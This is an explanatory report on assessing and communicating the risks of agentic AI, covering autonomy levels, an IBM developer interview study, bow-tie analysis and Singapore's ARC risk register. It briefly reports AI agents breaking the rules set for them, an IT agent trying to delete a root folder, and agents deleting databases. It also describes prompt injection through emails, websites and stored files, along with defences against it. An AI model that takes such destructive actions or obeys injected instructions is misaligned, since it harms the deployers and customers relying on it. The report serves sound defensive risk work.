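# Risk assessment and stakeholder communication for agentic AI deployments

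## What is being assessed, who must be told, and what counts as proof

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools that act on its surroundings. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers. Risk assessment for an agent means identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious each failure would be, and deciding what to do about it. Stakeholder communication means informing the people who use, buy, oversee or work beside the agent, the people its actions affect, and the regulators and auditors who check on it. Companies did both for earlier software, but agents make both harder because they act with little human involvement. A company may learn of a mistaken payment, for example, only after the agent has sent the money.

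### Agents and chatbots

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and that operate and act within an environment. An agent acts through software tools, such as a payment system or a web browser. It uses the information it looks up within a loop of planning and acting, and completes a task with limited supervision. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, points out in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that many AI assistants can also search the web, so this ability alone does not make a system an agent.

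A chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agents. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, which could cost them money only if they relied on it. More recently, the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its support bot after a mistyped email led a customer to think that a subscription price would more than double and the bot wrongly confirmed it. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) calls that bot an agent, but the harm again came from words. The list of tools a product can use is therefore a better guide to what it can damage than whether it is called a chatbot or an agent.

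Suppose a UK clothing retailer uses an agent to manage its refund inbox. The agent reads each customer's email, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and issues refunds of up to £100. It passes larger claims to a support employee. Like a chatbot, this agent can make false statements, but it can also pay the wrong person. Such a product is realistic, since Amazon Web Services announced new customer-service agents on 30 November 2026 (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026).

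### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy on five levels, according to the role left to the user. They illustrate every level with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The table shows their example alongside the refund agent, with the support employee as its user.

| Level and user's role | Research request | Refund inbox |
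|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | The employee handles each claim; the agent summarises the order on request |
| L2, collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis | Employee and agent share the claims; the employee can take over any of them |
| L3, consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to explore; the user comments but cannot take over | The agent leads and asks the employee how to treat a worn coat |
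| L4, approver | The agent chooses sources and data, and turns to the user for logins or a final sign-off | The agent settles claims up to £100 and needs approval above that |
| L5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read logs or switch it off | The agent settles every claim; the employee can read logs or switch it off |

The retailer's agent therefore runs at L4, although the underlying model does not require it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability (how well the agent performs) and agency (what its tools let it do). An agent with only a calculator could run unattended all day and do little damage. The autonomy level is therefore one input to a risk assessment, and the agent's tools and spending limits matter as much. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents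 into risk tiers, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which complicates what a company tells people. In the refund inbox, the customer's email starts the work, but the level describes the employee's control. Even at L1, the customer cannot approve, correct or stop anything.

The other complication is that different scales use the same labels for different levels. The DRCF has its own five steps (tool, assistant, operator, collaborator, autonomous actor). "Operator" is the middle step for the DRCF, whose labels describe the AI, but the lowest level for Feng and colleagues, because the user does the operating. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes another in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. A retailer's staff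 are much less likely to misread "it pays up to £100 without asking you" than "this is an operator-level agent", which gives them almost no information.

### Who knows what

Several organisations stand between the AI model and the customer's bank account, and each sees a different part of the system.

| Party | In the example | Knows | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the AI model | How it trained and tested the model | The retailer's refund rules and customers |
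| Developer | The software firm that built the agent | The instructions, tools and built-in limits | Full insight into the model; each client's settings |
| Deployer | The retailer | Its policy, its customers and the permissions it granted | Any means of inspecting the model |
| User | The support employee | The claims that reach a person | A view of the claims that the agent settled alone |
| Affected person | The customer | What they bought and whether the money came | Often, the reason for a refusal, or the fact that an AI made it |
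| Regulator | The data protection authority, for example | The law and the complaints it receives | Routine access to the retailer's logs |
| Auditor | An independent examiner | How to test claims against records | Anything that nobody recorded |

One company may fill two of these roles, as when a model provider also builds the agent. When different companies fill them, the gaps are hard to close. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to configure their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every deployment, while the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The DRCF uses the phrase "many hands problem" for the way accountability fragments across such a chain.

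The developer and the retailer therefore have to tell each other about risks. The developer may know that the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email, and the retailer needs to know that before it connects the inbox. The retailer knows that it sells gift cards, which a thief can spend within minutes, and the developer will not design for that unless someone mentions it. Customers have the most direct evidence of an agent's error but the least information about its cause, and the DRCF warns that people may find it difficult to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund.

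### Likelihood, severity and residual risk

Likelihood is how often a failure will probably happen, and severity is how much harm it does. Suppose the refund agent pays out on the wrong order in one email out of 200, at an average loss of £40. With 1,000 emails a week, the retailer should expect five errors and a loss of £200 each week. It then adds a safeguard, a check that the sender's address matches the order, which stops four out of five errors. The residual risk is the one error a week that remains, with an average loss of £40, and someone at the retailer has to accept it, reduce it further or withdraw the agent.

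The retailer's risk register lists each risk with its scores, its safeguards and the person responsible. Likelihood and severity need separate columns, because multiplying them can hide a rare disaster. For example, an email with hidden instructions might trigger hundreds of refunds in one night. If that happens once in ten years, the average weekly loss looks harmless, but the retailer still needs a cap on total daily payments.

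### Why a single assessment does not last

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% each:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 tasks in 100 would contain at least one error. To complete 99% of tasks without an error, the agent would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each step.

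Independence means that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at another. The refund agent's steps are not independent, because if it opens the wrong order at step three, every later step starts from that order. More generally, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds moderate evidence that error rates rise after a first error in coding, tool-use and reasoning tasks.

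*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula directly. It gave 19 models jobs in simulated business systems, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks on average, so the formula predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20. The actual rate was 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding two groups of chains that the models almost never passed, the formula predicted 41.4% and the models reached 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the start of a job tends to cope with the remainder, which concentrates failures in the same runs.

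By contrast, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster over long tasks than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation between errors. Correlation alone is a doubtful explanation, because clustered errors leave more runs without errors at the same average rate. The faster fall suggests that errors also become more frequent as the task goes on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independence as a useful but unconfirmed starting model. The retailer can use the 82% as a first estimate, but it then has to test complete refunds, from email to payment.

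Those tests need to be repeated. Wan and colleagues ran each task five times. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The share solved every time matters more for a refund agent, because a repeated attempt may pay the customer twice. The agents also seldom asked for help. Of the 1,710 attempts at chains that no model ever passed, only 8 ended with the agent requesting clarification or reporting that it was stuck. This is a reason to prefer a fixed £100 limit in the payment software over an instruction to "ask when unsure".

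Some mistakes also go uncorrected. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. Even if an employee spots a mistaken refund an hour later, they may be unable to recover the money, and they cannot unsend an email that disclosed another customer's address.

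Finally, the agent itself changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy for a given set of tools and environment, and they argue that a change to either can invalidate the certificate. The same reasoning applies to a risk assessment. The retailer might raise the limit to £500, or let the agent edit delivery addresses, which would allow a fraudster to redirect a parcel and then claim a refund for it. The model provider might replace the model. After any of these changes, the original assessment no longer describes the agent in use.

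### Assessing, telling and proving

Assessing a risk, communicating it, and proving that people received and understood the message are separate tasks, and a company can do one without the others. The retailer's risk team may record misdirected refunds in a register that nobody in customer support opens. Or the retailer may print "AI can make mistakes" under every email without having assessed the risks, leaving customers unsure what mistakes to look for and whom to contact.

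Proof is the task that companies can most easily think they have completed when they haven't. A mail log shows that the retailer sent its staff a warning, and a ticked box shows that an employee clicked, but neither shows that the employee understood the warning. A better test would give each employee ten past claims, two of which the agent got wrong, and record who caught the errors. Approval logs don't prove careful review either. Feng and colleagues worry that users of L4 agents will drift into rubber-stamping, and an employee who approves 400 refunds at two seconds each still leaves a complete log.

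UK regulators already ask for parts of this. The DRCF reports that the data protection regulator stresses that organisations should keep records and capture the reasons for decisions. Financial firms may have to show that customers get the information they need at the right time and in a form they can understand. For the refund agent, evidence of communication would be a file that records whom the retailer told about each risk, what it told them, when and in what form, and what they did next. The retailer has to build that file as it goes, because once the agent has changed three times, nobody can reliably reconstruct which warning an employee had read on the day of a bad refund.

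## How 35 developers at IBM judge the risks of their agents

Deployers learn about an agent's risks largely from what its developers noticed and passed on. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had built agents for people to use directly and had already worked on reducing the risks. The developers came from different product teams, with seven working on customer support agents, seven on IT agents, six on corporate services, and the rest in fields such as banking, sales and healthcare. They judged risks mostly by the damage they could do to the product, and many of their safeguards took away some of the freedom that made the agents useful.

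### How the interviews worked

Each developer first chose three principles from a list of eight that worried them most for their product. The list included privacy and security, accountability, fairness, and human, social and environmental wellbeing. The developer then rated, for those three principles only, how relevant a set of agent risks was to the product.

In a remote interview of about an hour, each developer recalled recent team discussions of risks under each principle and then ranked five risks by importance. The researchers had picked these five at random from the risks that developer had rated as relevant. Finally, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

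Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into themes and counted how many developers raised each one. They did not ask everyone about the same list of risks, so if 8 of the 35 developers mentioned a risk, the other 27 may have thought it just as serious.

### Bow-tie analysis

A bow-tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Preventive controls, placed between the causes and the event, are meant to stop it from happening. Protective controls, placed between the event and the consequences, limit the damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the diagram as a fault tree, which traces how causes lead to an event, joined to an event tree, which traces what may follow.

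*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) illustrates the steps with a factory product that fails to meet its requirements. A worker might accidentally use the wrong material, so the factory labels its materials with stickers. If the factory still makes a faulty product, a check at the warehouse can stop it from reaching a customer.

For an agent, the event might be a deletion. One IBM developer reported that the cybersecurity team had flagged an IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. The bow-tie diagram below combines causes, consequences and controls from several of the interviews.

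| Part of the bow-tie | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent breaks a rule in its written instructions | Preventive: the user has to confirm each deletion |
| Cause | An attacker sends the agent a malicious prompt | Preventive: a filter screens prompts and uploaded files |
| Cause | A user makes a vague request | Preventive: the system rewrites the request as specific steps |
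| **Event** | **The agent deletes something it should have kept** | |
| Consequence | A connected system stops working | Protective: the team undoes the deletion or switches to a backup |
| Consequence | Nobody can tell what went wrong | Protective: a trace records the agent's steps |

The diagram makes missing controls easy to spot. For example, two developers pointed out that some agent actions are irreversible. If a deletion can't be undone, the team loses one of its protective controls and has to rely more on preventive ones.

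Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties partly because leaders and auditors can understand them quickly. They also warn that some diagrams need strong protection, since an attacker could use them to find weak points. A developer might therefore give a deployer the full diagram and publish only a simplified one.

The method assumes a straight line from cause to consequence and ignores interactions, but an agent's early mistake can change every later step. It also tends to record what people already know, so a developer who has never considered job losses is unlikely to discover them by drawing a diagram. More detailed versions add "escalation factors", conditions that make a control fail. For the deletion, one would be a user who confirms every request without reading it.

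### The risks that developers raised

Lee and colleagues identified ten risks in the developers' accounts of what worried them.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Model inaccuracy | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal or proprietary information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Agents breaking the rules set for them | 8 |
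| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

Chatbots are inaccurate too, but the developers worried that an agent carries its errors forward into later steps. One set a minimum performance of 80% for an IT agent, saying that below this level it would be "actively harming your system". Traceability mattered to both developers and clients. A consultant whose clients used agents in regulated or high-stakes settings said these clients needed a record of "each and every step".

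Developers worry about broken rules because teams usually set limits, such as which data an agent may share, by writing instructions into its prompt, and the model may fail to follow them. One developer said "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints."

Developers also disagreed about who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it worked badly. Another objected that a company wouldn't want to fire an employee for the agent's error. A deployer should find out which view its developer holds before asking staff to approve an agent's actions, because that view affects what those staff need to know about their own liability.

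Nine developers considered agents too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, and one reported "zero resources available" for learning about the risks. Eight said hype was an obstacle because teams were still arguing about what agents could realistically do. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance software at the time, but these evidently did not give every team usable guidance. The researchers did not assess how well either covered agents.

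### What moved a risk up the ranking

When developers explained their rankings, 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned whether people would adopt it, 12 mentioned failures in live use and 11 mentioned regulatory compliance. Nine considered whether a risk mattered to clients or to current business goals.

Developers could rank the same error differently for different products. One whose agent answered questions about credit cards refused to treat an invented answer as "just a silly mistake", because it could cost users heavily. Another prioritized redundant actions, in which an agent repeats steps, because they would frustrate users. A third moved the exploitation of users' trust down the list because it was "much longer along the road map".

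Fourteen developers also ranked risks partly by their confidence in the model, tools and design, and tended to rank a risk lower if they trusted those parts to handle it. One worried less about mistaken tool calls because the larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". Such a judgement needs evidence from the product itself rather than a general impression.

Developers ranked some risks higher because nobody knew how to fix them. A developer of a sales and marketing agent put leaks of proprietary data near the top for this reason. Others ranked risks lower when the fix looked simple. The ranking recorded how important developers considered each risk, not how much work they did on it, so a team may make little progress on the risk it ranks first.

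### What held the work back

The most common obstacle, raised by 22 developers, was the engineering work that safeguards require. Each safeguard adds complexity to an already complicated system, and the team has to maintain it as new attacks appear. Twelve developers described a trade-off between safeguards and the agent's performance, ten said safeguards competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure.

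Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and regarded regulatory concerns as "not really my concern". Another depended on a tool with a security weakness that the team responsible did not consider a priority, so the developer's own team had to look for workarounds. A retailer that buys its agent from a software firm, which rents the model from a third company, has even less power to get a weakness fixed than these colleagues at one company. Naming an owner for each control in the bow-tie would at least reveal any missing owner before launch.

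Ten developers lacked the means to assess risks properly. One said of a legal and compliance agent that "there is almost no way to say that this is correct". Another needed examples specific to the client's field but could not get enough from the client. Deployers can help by providing tests that no general benchmark can replace. For example, a retailer could give its developer several hundred past refund claims, with personal details removed and the correct outcomes marked.

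### Safeguards that make the agent less agentic

Many safeguards restricted the agent. Fifteen developers limited its adaptability, for example by fixing its sequence of actions or the format of its answers. Eight limited its tools and surroundings. Seven limited its autonomy, mainly by asking users to approve or revise actions, and five gave it easier or narrower goals.

One developer's team had replaced a structured keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries for Jira, a task-tracking program, because the team wanted "a more adaptable solution". The agent's results were harder to repeat. The developer now described the agent as a "predefined workflow". Such a workflow lacks much of the adaptability the team had wanted.

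Lee and colleagues call this a tension between capability and risk control. Another developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." The retailer with the refund inbox faces the same choice. If an employee had to approve every refund, the retailer could catch many wrong payments, but the employee would have to review up to 1,000 claims a week.

Some safeguards limit an agent's autonomy more than others. Nine developers controlled which data and tools an agent could reach, in some cases by giving it only the permissions of the person using it. Eleven filtered sensitive or harmful material out of the agent's inputs or outputs. These measures can leave the agent free to plan its work. Lee and colleagues also count reversible actions among the restrictions, but an agent may need fewer limits on what it tries if the team can undo its actions. A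 narrow remit does not always make an agent less useful either, since a refund agent does not need to browse the web.

Many safeguards use the same technology as the agent. Fourteen developers checked the agent's work, often with a second AI model that reviewed its reasoning or output. Seventeen worried that safeguards were inconsistent, and one complained that adding such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". A second model can still catch errors if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. The inconsistency is another reason to keep the refund agent's £100 limit in the payment software.

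### What the developers told users

Thirteen developers made the agent's behaviour more visible to users through traces, notices, explanations or references to sources. A trace records the steps the agent took and the information it relied on. The developer of a banking agent used traces "to not lose trust, [and] to gain trust". Another saw source references as a way to remind users that "AI can make mistakes" and to let them check a summary against the original.

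Six developers helped users state their goals clearly. One provided sample requests and documentation showing which wording called up which tool. This is risk communication too, because users who understand what a request will trigger are less likely to start the wrong action.

One developer who had used a disclaimer about possible errors said it was easy to do but called it "a crappy solution" and "just giving up". A general disclaimer leaves users to check the output themselves and work out what to check and how. With a source reference, users can compare the output against the source, and a trace may show where the agent went wrong. Neither is enough for an action that takes effect immediately, such as a refund.

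The interviews can't show whether any of these messages worked, because Lee and colleagues spoke to developers, not users. They didn't measure how many people opened a trace, followed a reference or caught an error as a result. The developers' reasons also suggest a conflict of interest. A company that shows traces to gain trust may prefer the ones that look reassuring, but users most need to see the doubtful cases.

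### Jobs, privacy and the public

Lee and colleagues argue that developers paid less attention to harms further from the product, particularly job losses and threats to privacy. They contrast this with a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2023), in which about 10,000 people in ten countries put job availability and privacy among their main concerns about AI.

More recent US surveys also find these worries. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Both surveys asked about each concern directly, which makes it easy for people to agree.

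In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) instead asked 960 people in the United States to explain their opinion of generative AI's impact in their own words. Job losses came up in 12.8% of the answers, environmental damage in 11.6% and loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%. About 43% of the answers were entirely positive. Participants seldom mentioned how AI companies collect and use data. The questions were about chatbots rather than agents, and 93% of the participants already used generative AI, so they were more familiar with it than the general public.

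People's concerns also depended on what the researchers showed them. In one scenario, a user asks a chatbot for nearby places to visit. Among participants who read only that, 8 predicted wasted time, the most common answer, and 4 predicted physical injury. Others also read that the chatbot had replied with a real person's name, email address and phone number. Ten of them, about half the group, named the disclosure of private information as a harm. Many people may therefore care about privacy but not think of it until someone describes a specific failure.

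The same caution applies to the developers. Job losses came under the principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing, which only three of the 35 chose. The other 32 could not have ranked job losses, because the risk was not on their boards. It appeared on only one board, where the developer ranked it fourth out of five. The study is therefore good evidence that job losses seldom came to mind as a leading concern for a particular product, but weak evidence of how developers would rank them if asked.

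On privacy, the rankings in the paper's appendix fit poorly with its conclusion. Eighteen developers chose privacy and security as a main concern. Sixteen then had a leak of personal, proprietary or confidential information on their board, and 13 of those ranked it first. One explanation is that this category combines customers' personal data with company secrets, and that developers often had their clients in mind. One developer prioritized leaks of personal data because "clients are always concerned" about them. A customer may have a more basic objection, that the agent reads her messages at all. Developers and the public seem to differ widely on jobs, while on privacy they may differ mainly over whose information counts and whether the agent should have it.

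Job losses are also partly outside a developer's control. The firm that builds a refund agent may not know whether the retailer plans to retrain its support staff or dismiss them. The retailer should include that risk in its assessment and tell its employees about it. Lee and colleagues suggest tools that prompt developers to consider more distant harms, but these prompts are of little use if nobody at the firms involved is responsible for acting on the answers.

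Public worries can still affect a developer's ranking when they threaten adoption, which 13 developers considered. Companies have reason to take that threat seriously, since Pew Research Center found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But only people who can refuse the product have this influence, which excludes a support employee who loses their job to an agent they had no say in buying.

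### How far the findings reach

All 35 developers worked for IBM, and the evidence is their own account of what they did. Nobody inspected the products or tested whether the safeguards worked. Lee and colleagues also recruited people with experience of addressing agent risks, so the group was probably more aware of these risks than developers in general. Developers elsewhere may have larger blind spots and fewer safeguards. The three people who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, although authors from outside the company helped to develop the themes.

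Research outside IBM also supports the finding about limited autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and held 20 in-depth interviews with teams that run agents. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Practitioners restricted autonomy deliberately to keep their systems stable. The exact figures are from 2025 and may already be out of date. The research concentrated on technical decisions, so it supports what the IBM developers said about restricting agents but does not show whether developers elsewhere give jobs and privacy the same priority.

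## Singapore's step-by-step method for assessing an agent

Some of the IBM developers lacked the means to assess an agent's risks, and a ready-made list would have given them a starting point. GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, publishes such a list in its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. A team using ARC describes its agent, looks up the risks that go with each part, scores them and chooses safeguards for the ones that matter. The TrustX framework has the same initials but is a different method. Singapore also has national guidance for organisations that deploy agents, which goes further than ARC on human approval and on what users need to know.

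### Components, design and capabilities

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) divides an agentic system into components, design and capabilities. The components are a single agent's AI model, instructions, memory and tools. Design covers how agents pass work to one another, what each may access and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own.

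GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* explains that a capability requires both an action and the means to perform it. An agent with a search tool but no network connection cannot search, so the team leaves that capability off the list. The framework has 13 capabilities in three categories.

| Category | Capabilities | In the refund inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: how the system plans and decides | Planning and goal management; delegating to other agents; tool use | The agent chooses which system to consult |
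| Interaction: how it deals with people and other systems | Natural language communication; handling images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet and search access; computer use; other software interfaces | The agent writes to customers in the retailer's name and pays refunds |
| Operational: what it does in its own environment | Code execution; file and data management; system management | The agent reads order records |

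Khoo and colleagues list capabilities instead of tools because several tools often do the same job and one tool can do many. A connection to GitHub, where programmers store code, might let an agent read the code or change it. Separate rules for each tool would also soon be out of date. They argue, too, that people without technical training find actions easier to understand than tools. A support manager at the retailer can confirm that the agent pays refunds, but probably could not review a list of its software connections.

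### How the risk register works

Every risk in ARC's register combines an element of the system with a way it can fail and a resulting harm. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, somebody manipulates it, or a tool or resource breaks down. They list nine kinds of harm, from data breaches and service outages to discriminatory content and misinformation. For example, an agent that can manage data might repeat queries to a database until the database stops responding.

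They suggest keeping only risks that research or real incidents support. This stops the register from filling with speculation, but it also delays adding new kinds of failure until someone has studied or experienced them.

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates risks that apply to every agent from those that apply only to agents with a particular capability, so that simpler agents have shorter lists of risks to assess. Khoo and colleagues found 38 applicable risks for a hypothetical agent that researches topics on the web, and 48 for one that builds web apps for people who cannot program.

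The team scores each risk for impact and likelihood, and drops those below its organisation's threshold. Each remaining risk comes with recommended controls at one of three levels. The team must adopt "cardinal" controls as written and should adopt or adapt "standard" ones. "Best practice" controls are for high-risk systems.

GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* defines the scores as follows and tells organisations to adjust them to their own circumstances.

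| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm, such as a temporary health problem | Likely; has happened in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm, such as stress | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
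| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely; requires inside knowledge, for example |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare; requires a very unlikely combination of factors |

### The Agentic Fact Checker

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies the method to a fact-checking system that the agency's staff built from six agents. A planner coordinates the work, a second agent splits a text into claims, and a third decides which claims are worth checking. Two more search the web and an internal knowledge base, and the last weighs the evidence.

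**Step 1 is to list the system's capabilities.** The team identified six: reasoning, planning, tool use and delegation, natural language communication, internet and search access, and file and data management. These names differ slightly from those in the paper by Khoo and colleagues. Capabilities belong to the whole system, so the Fact Checker counts as having web access even though only one of its agents searches the web.

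**Step 2: Scoring the risks.** The team identified 35 risks from these elements, 17 that apply to any agent and 18 that come from the capabilities. It multiplied each risk's impact by its likelihood and kept every risk that scored above 9, the score for a risk rated 3 on both.

| Score | Number of risks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | Kept |
| 16 | 3 | Kept |
| 6 | 5 | Dropped |
| 4 | 3 | Dropped |
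| 3 | 2 | Dropped |
| 2 | 8 | Dropped |
| 1 | 11 | Dropped |

**Step 3: attach controls.** The six remaining risks form the working register.

| Risk | Impact × likelihood | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| The system relies on unreliable websites | 5 × 4 = 20 | Favour government sites and established publishers; require more than one source for some claims |
| A website contains hidden instructions that the system follows | 4 × 5 = 20 | Screen and filter web content; use structured search services |
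| A tool accepts harmful input without checking it | 4 × 5 = 20 | Reject input in the wrong format |
| The system states falsehoods | 4 × 4 = 16 | Base answers on retrieved documents; warn users; help them check answers against the original |
| A model with weak safety training follows malicious prompts | 4 × 4 = 16 | Clean or restrict the input |
| A stored file contains hidden instructions that the system follows | 4 × 4 = 16 | Check new data; scan unknown files |

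Four of the six entries are forms of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI model will read. The number of entries in a register therefore doesn't reliably show how many separate threats there are. A good control might reduce several scores at once, but several controls might also fail against the same attack.

The controls the team recommended for false statements include a visible warning to users about errors and a way for them to compare an answer with its source. A deployer can therefore use a register to identify which risks users need to know about, but only if those risks pass the threshold.

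**Step 4: assess the residual risk.** The team identified three risks that would remain and planned a response to each. Sophisticated prompt injection might still get through, so the team would monitor the system's activity for anomalies. False information introduced early might spread through later checks, so users would be able to rate answers and report problems. The system might also misjudge sources in specialised fields, so the team would begin with small pilots and have experts check the answers.

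The second of these is close to a risk that the team had dropped. In step 2, the team gave a score of 6 to the risk of early errors spreading through the chain of agents, partly because the agents could check one another's work. In step 4, it warned that such checks may miss false reasoning that appears consistent. Readers can spot this discrepancy because GovTech published all 35 scores with reasons. Other teams should also keep a record of the risks they drop, since an auditor who saw only GovTech's final six risks could not tell which ones the threshold had removed.

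### What changes when a score or the threshold moves

Small changes to the threshold or the scores don't alter the Fact Checker's result. None of its risks scored between 7 and 15, so any threshold from 6 to 15 produces the same six risks. Changing any single impact or likelihood score by one point also makes no difference. The five risks that scored 6 could rise to 9 at most, which is still not above the threshold. If the rule were "9 or more", however, a one-point change could bring any of those five back.

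Larger changes to the threshold have more effect. At 2 times 2, the team would keep 11 risks. At 4 times 4, it would keep only three and would drop the risk of false statements, which GovTech Singapore describes as undermining the system's core purpose.

Some individual scores are also debatable. The team rated the likelihood of attackers planting false facts in the knowledge base at 2, but rated the likelihood of them planting hidden instructions in stored data at 4. Both attacks require getting text into the same knowledge base. With a likelihood of 4, planted facts would score 12 and be added to the register.

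Another score depends on who uses the system. The risk of unqualified medical, financial or legal advice was rated 2 for impact and 3 for likelihood, partly because the Fact Checker was for internal use. If GovTech opened it to the public, a wrong answer about medication could injure someone. Raising the impact to 4 would bring the score to 12, with no change to the software.

Khoo and colleagues set separate minimum scores for impact and likelihood in their two imaginary examples. For the research agent, minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood left 10 of the 38 risks, with 17 controls. For the app-building agent, minimums of 3 for both left 25 of the 48 risks. They attribute the longer list partly to the lower minimum for likelihood and partly to the agent's wider powers.

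One of those 25 was the deletion of files or databases. Khoo and colleagues gave it a likelihood of 4 because similar agents had done it before, but they also described it as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. An assessor who gave more weight to its rarity might choose 2, which would remove the risk from the list. Two people should therefore score each risk independently and discuss any disagreements.

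### What multiplying the scores can hide

Impact and likelihood scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank risks but do not measure how far apart they are. On GovTech's scale, a loss with an impact of 4 is more than ten times as large as one with an impact of 2, but multiplying the scores treats it as only twice as large.

This can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one failure costs $5,000 and has a 90% chance of happening in a year, while another costs $500,000 and has a 5% chance. GovTech does not attach percentages to its likelihood scores, but 5 and 2 would be reasonable scores for these two failures.

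| | Frequent small loss | Rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Impact × likelihood | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Result with a threshold of 9 | Kept | Dropped |
| Expected yearly loss | $5,000 × 0.90 = $4,500 | $500,000 × 0.05 = $25,000 |

The team would keep the smaller problem and drop the one with more than five times the expected loss. A catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 would score even lower, at 5.

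Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood avoids some of these errors. GovTech Singapore offers three sample rules for organisations with different appetites for risk. The conservative rule keeps a risk if both scores are at least 3, or if the impact is at least 4 whatever the likelihood. The moderate rule keeps a risk only if both scores are at least 3. The aggressive rule, for internal tools and early start-ups, keeps a risk if the impact is at least 4 and the likelihood at least 3, or if the impact is 5 whatever the likelihood.

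| Impact, likelihood | Product above 9 | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| 4, 2 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3, 3 | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 2, 5 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Oddly, the moderate rule drops an unlikely catastrophe that the aggressive rule keeps. GovTech suggests the moderate rule for online shops, among others, and a retailer that adopts it should add an exception for high-impact risks. The Fact Checker example doesn't show this difference because all four rules select the same six risks for it.

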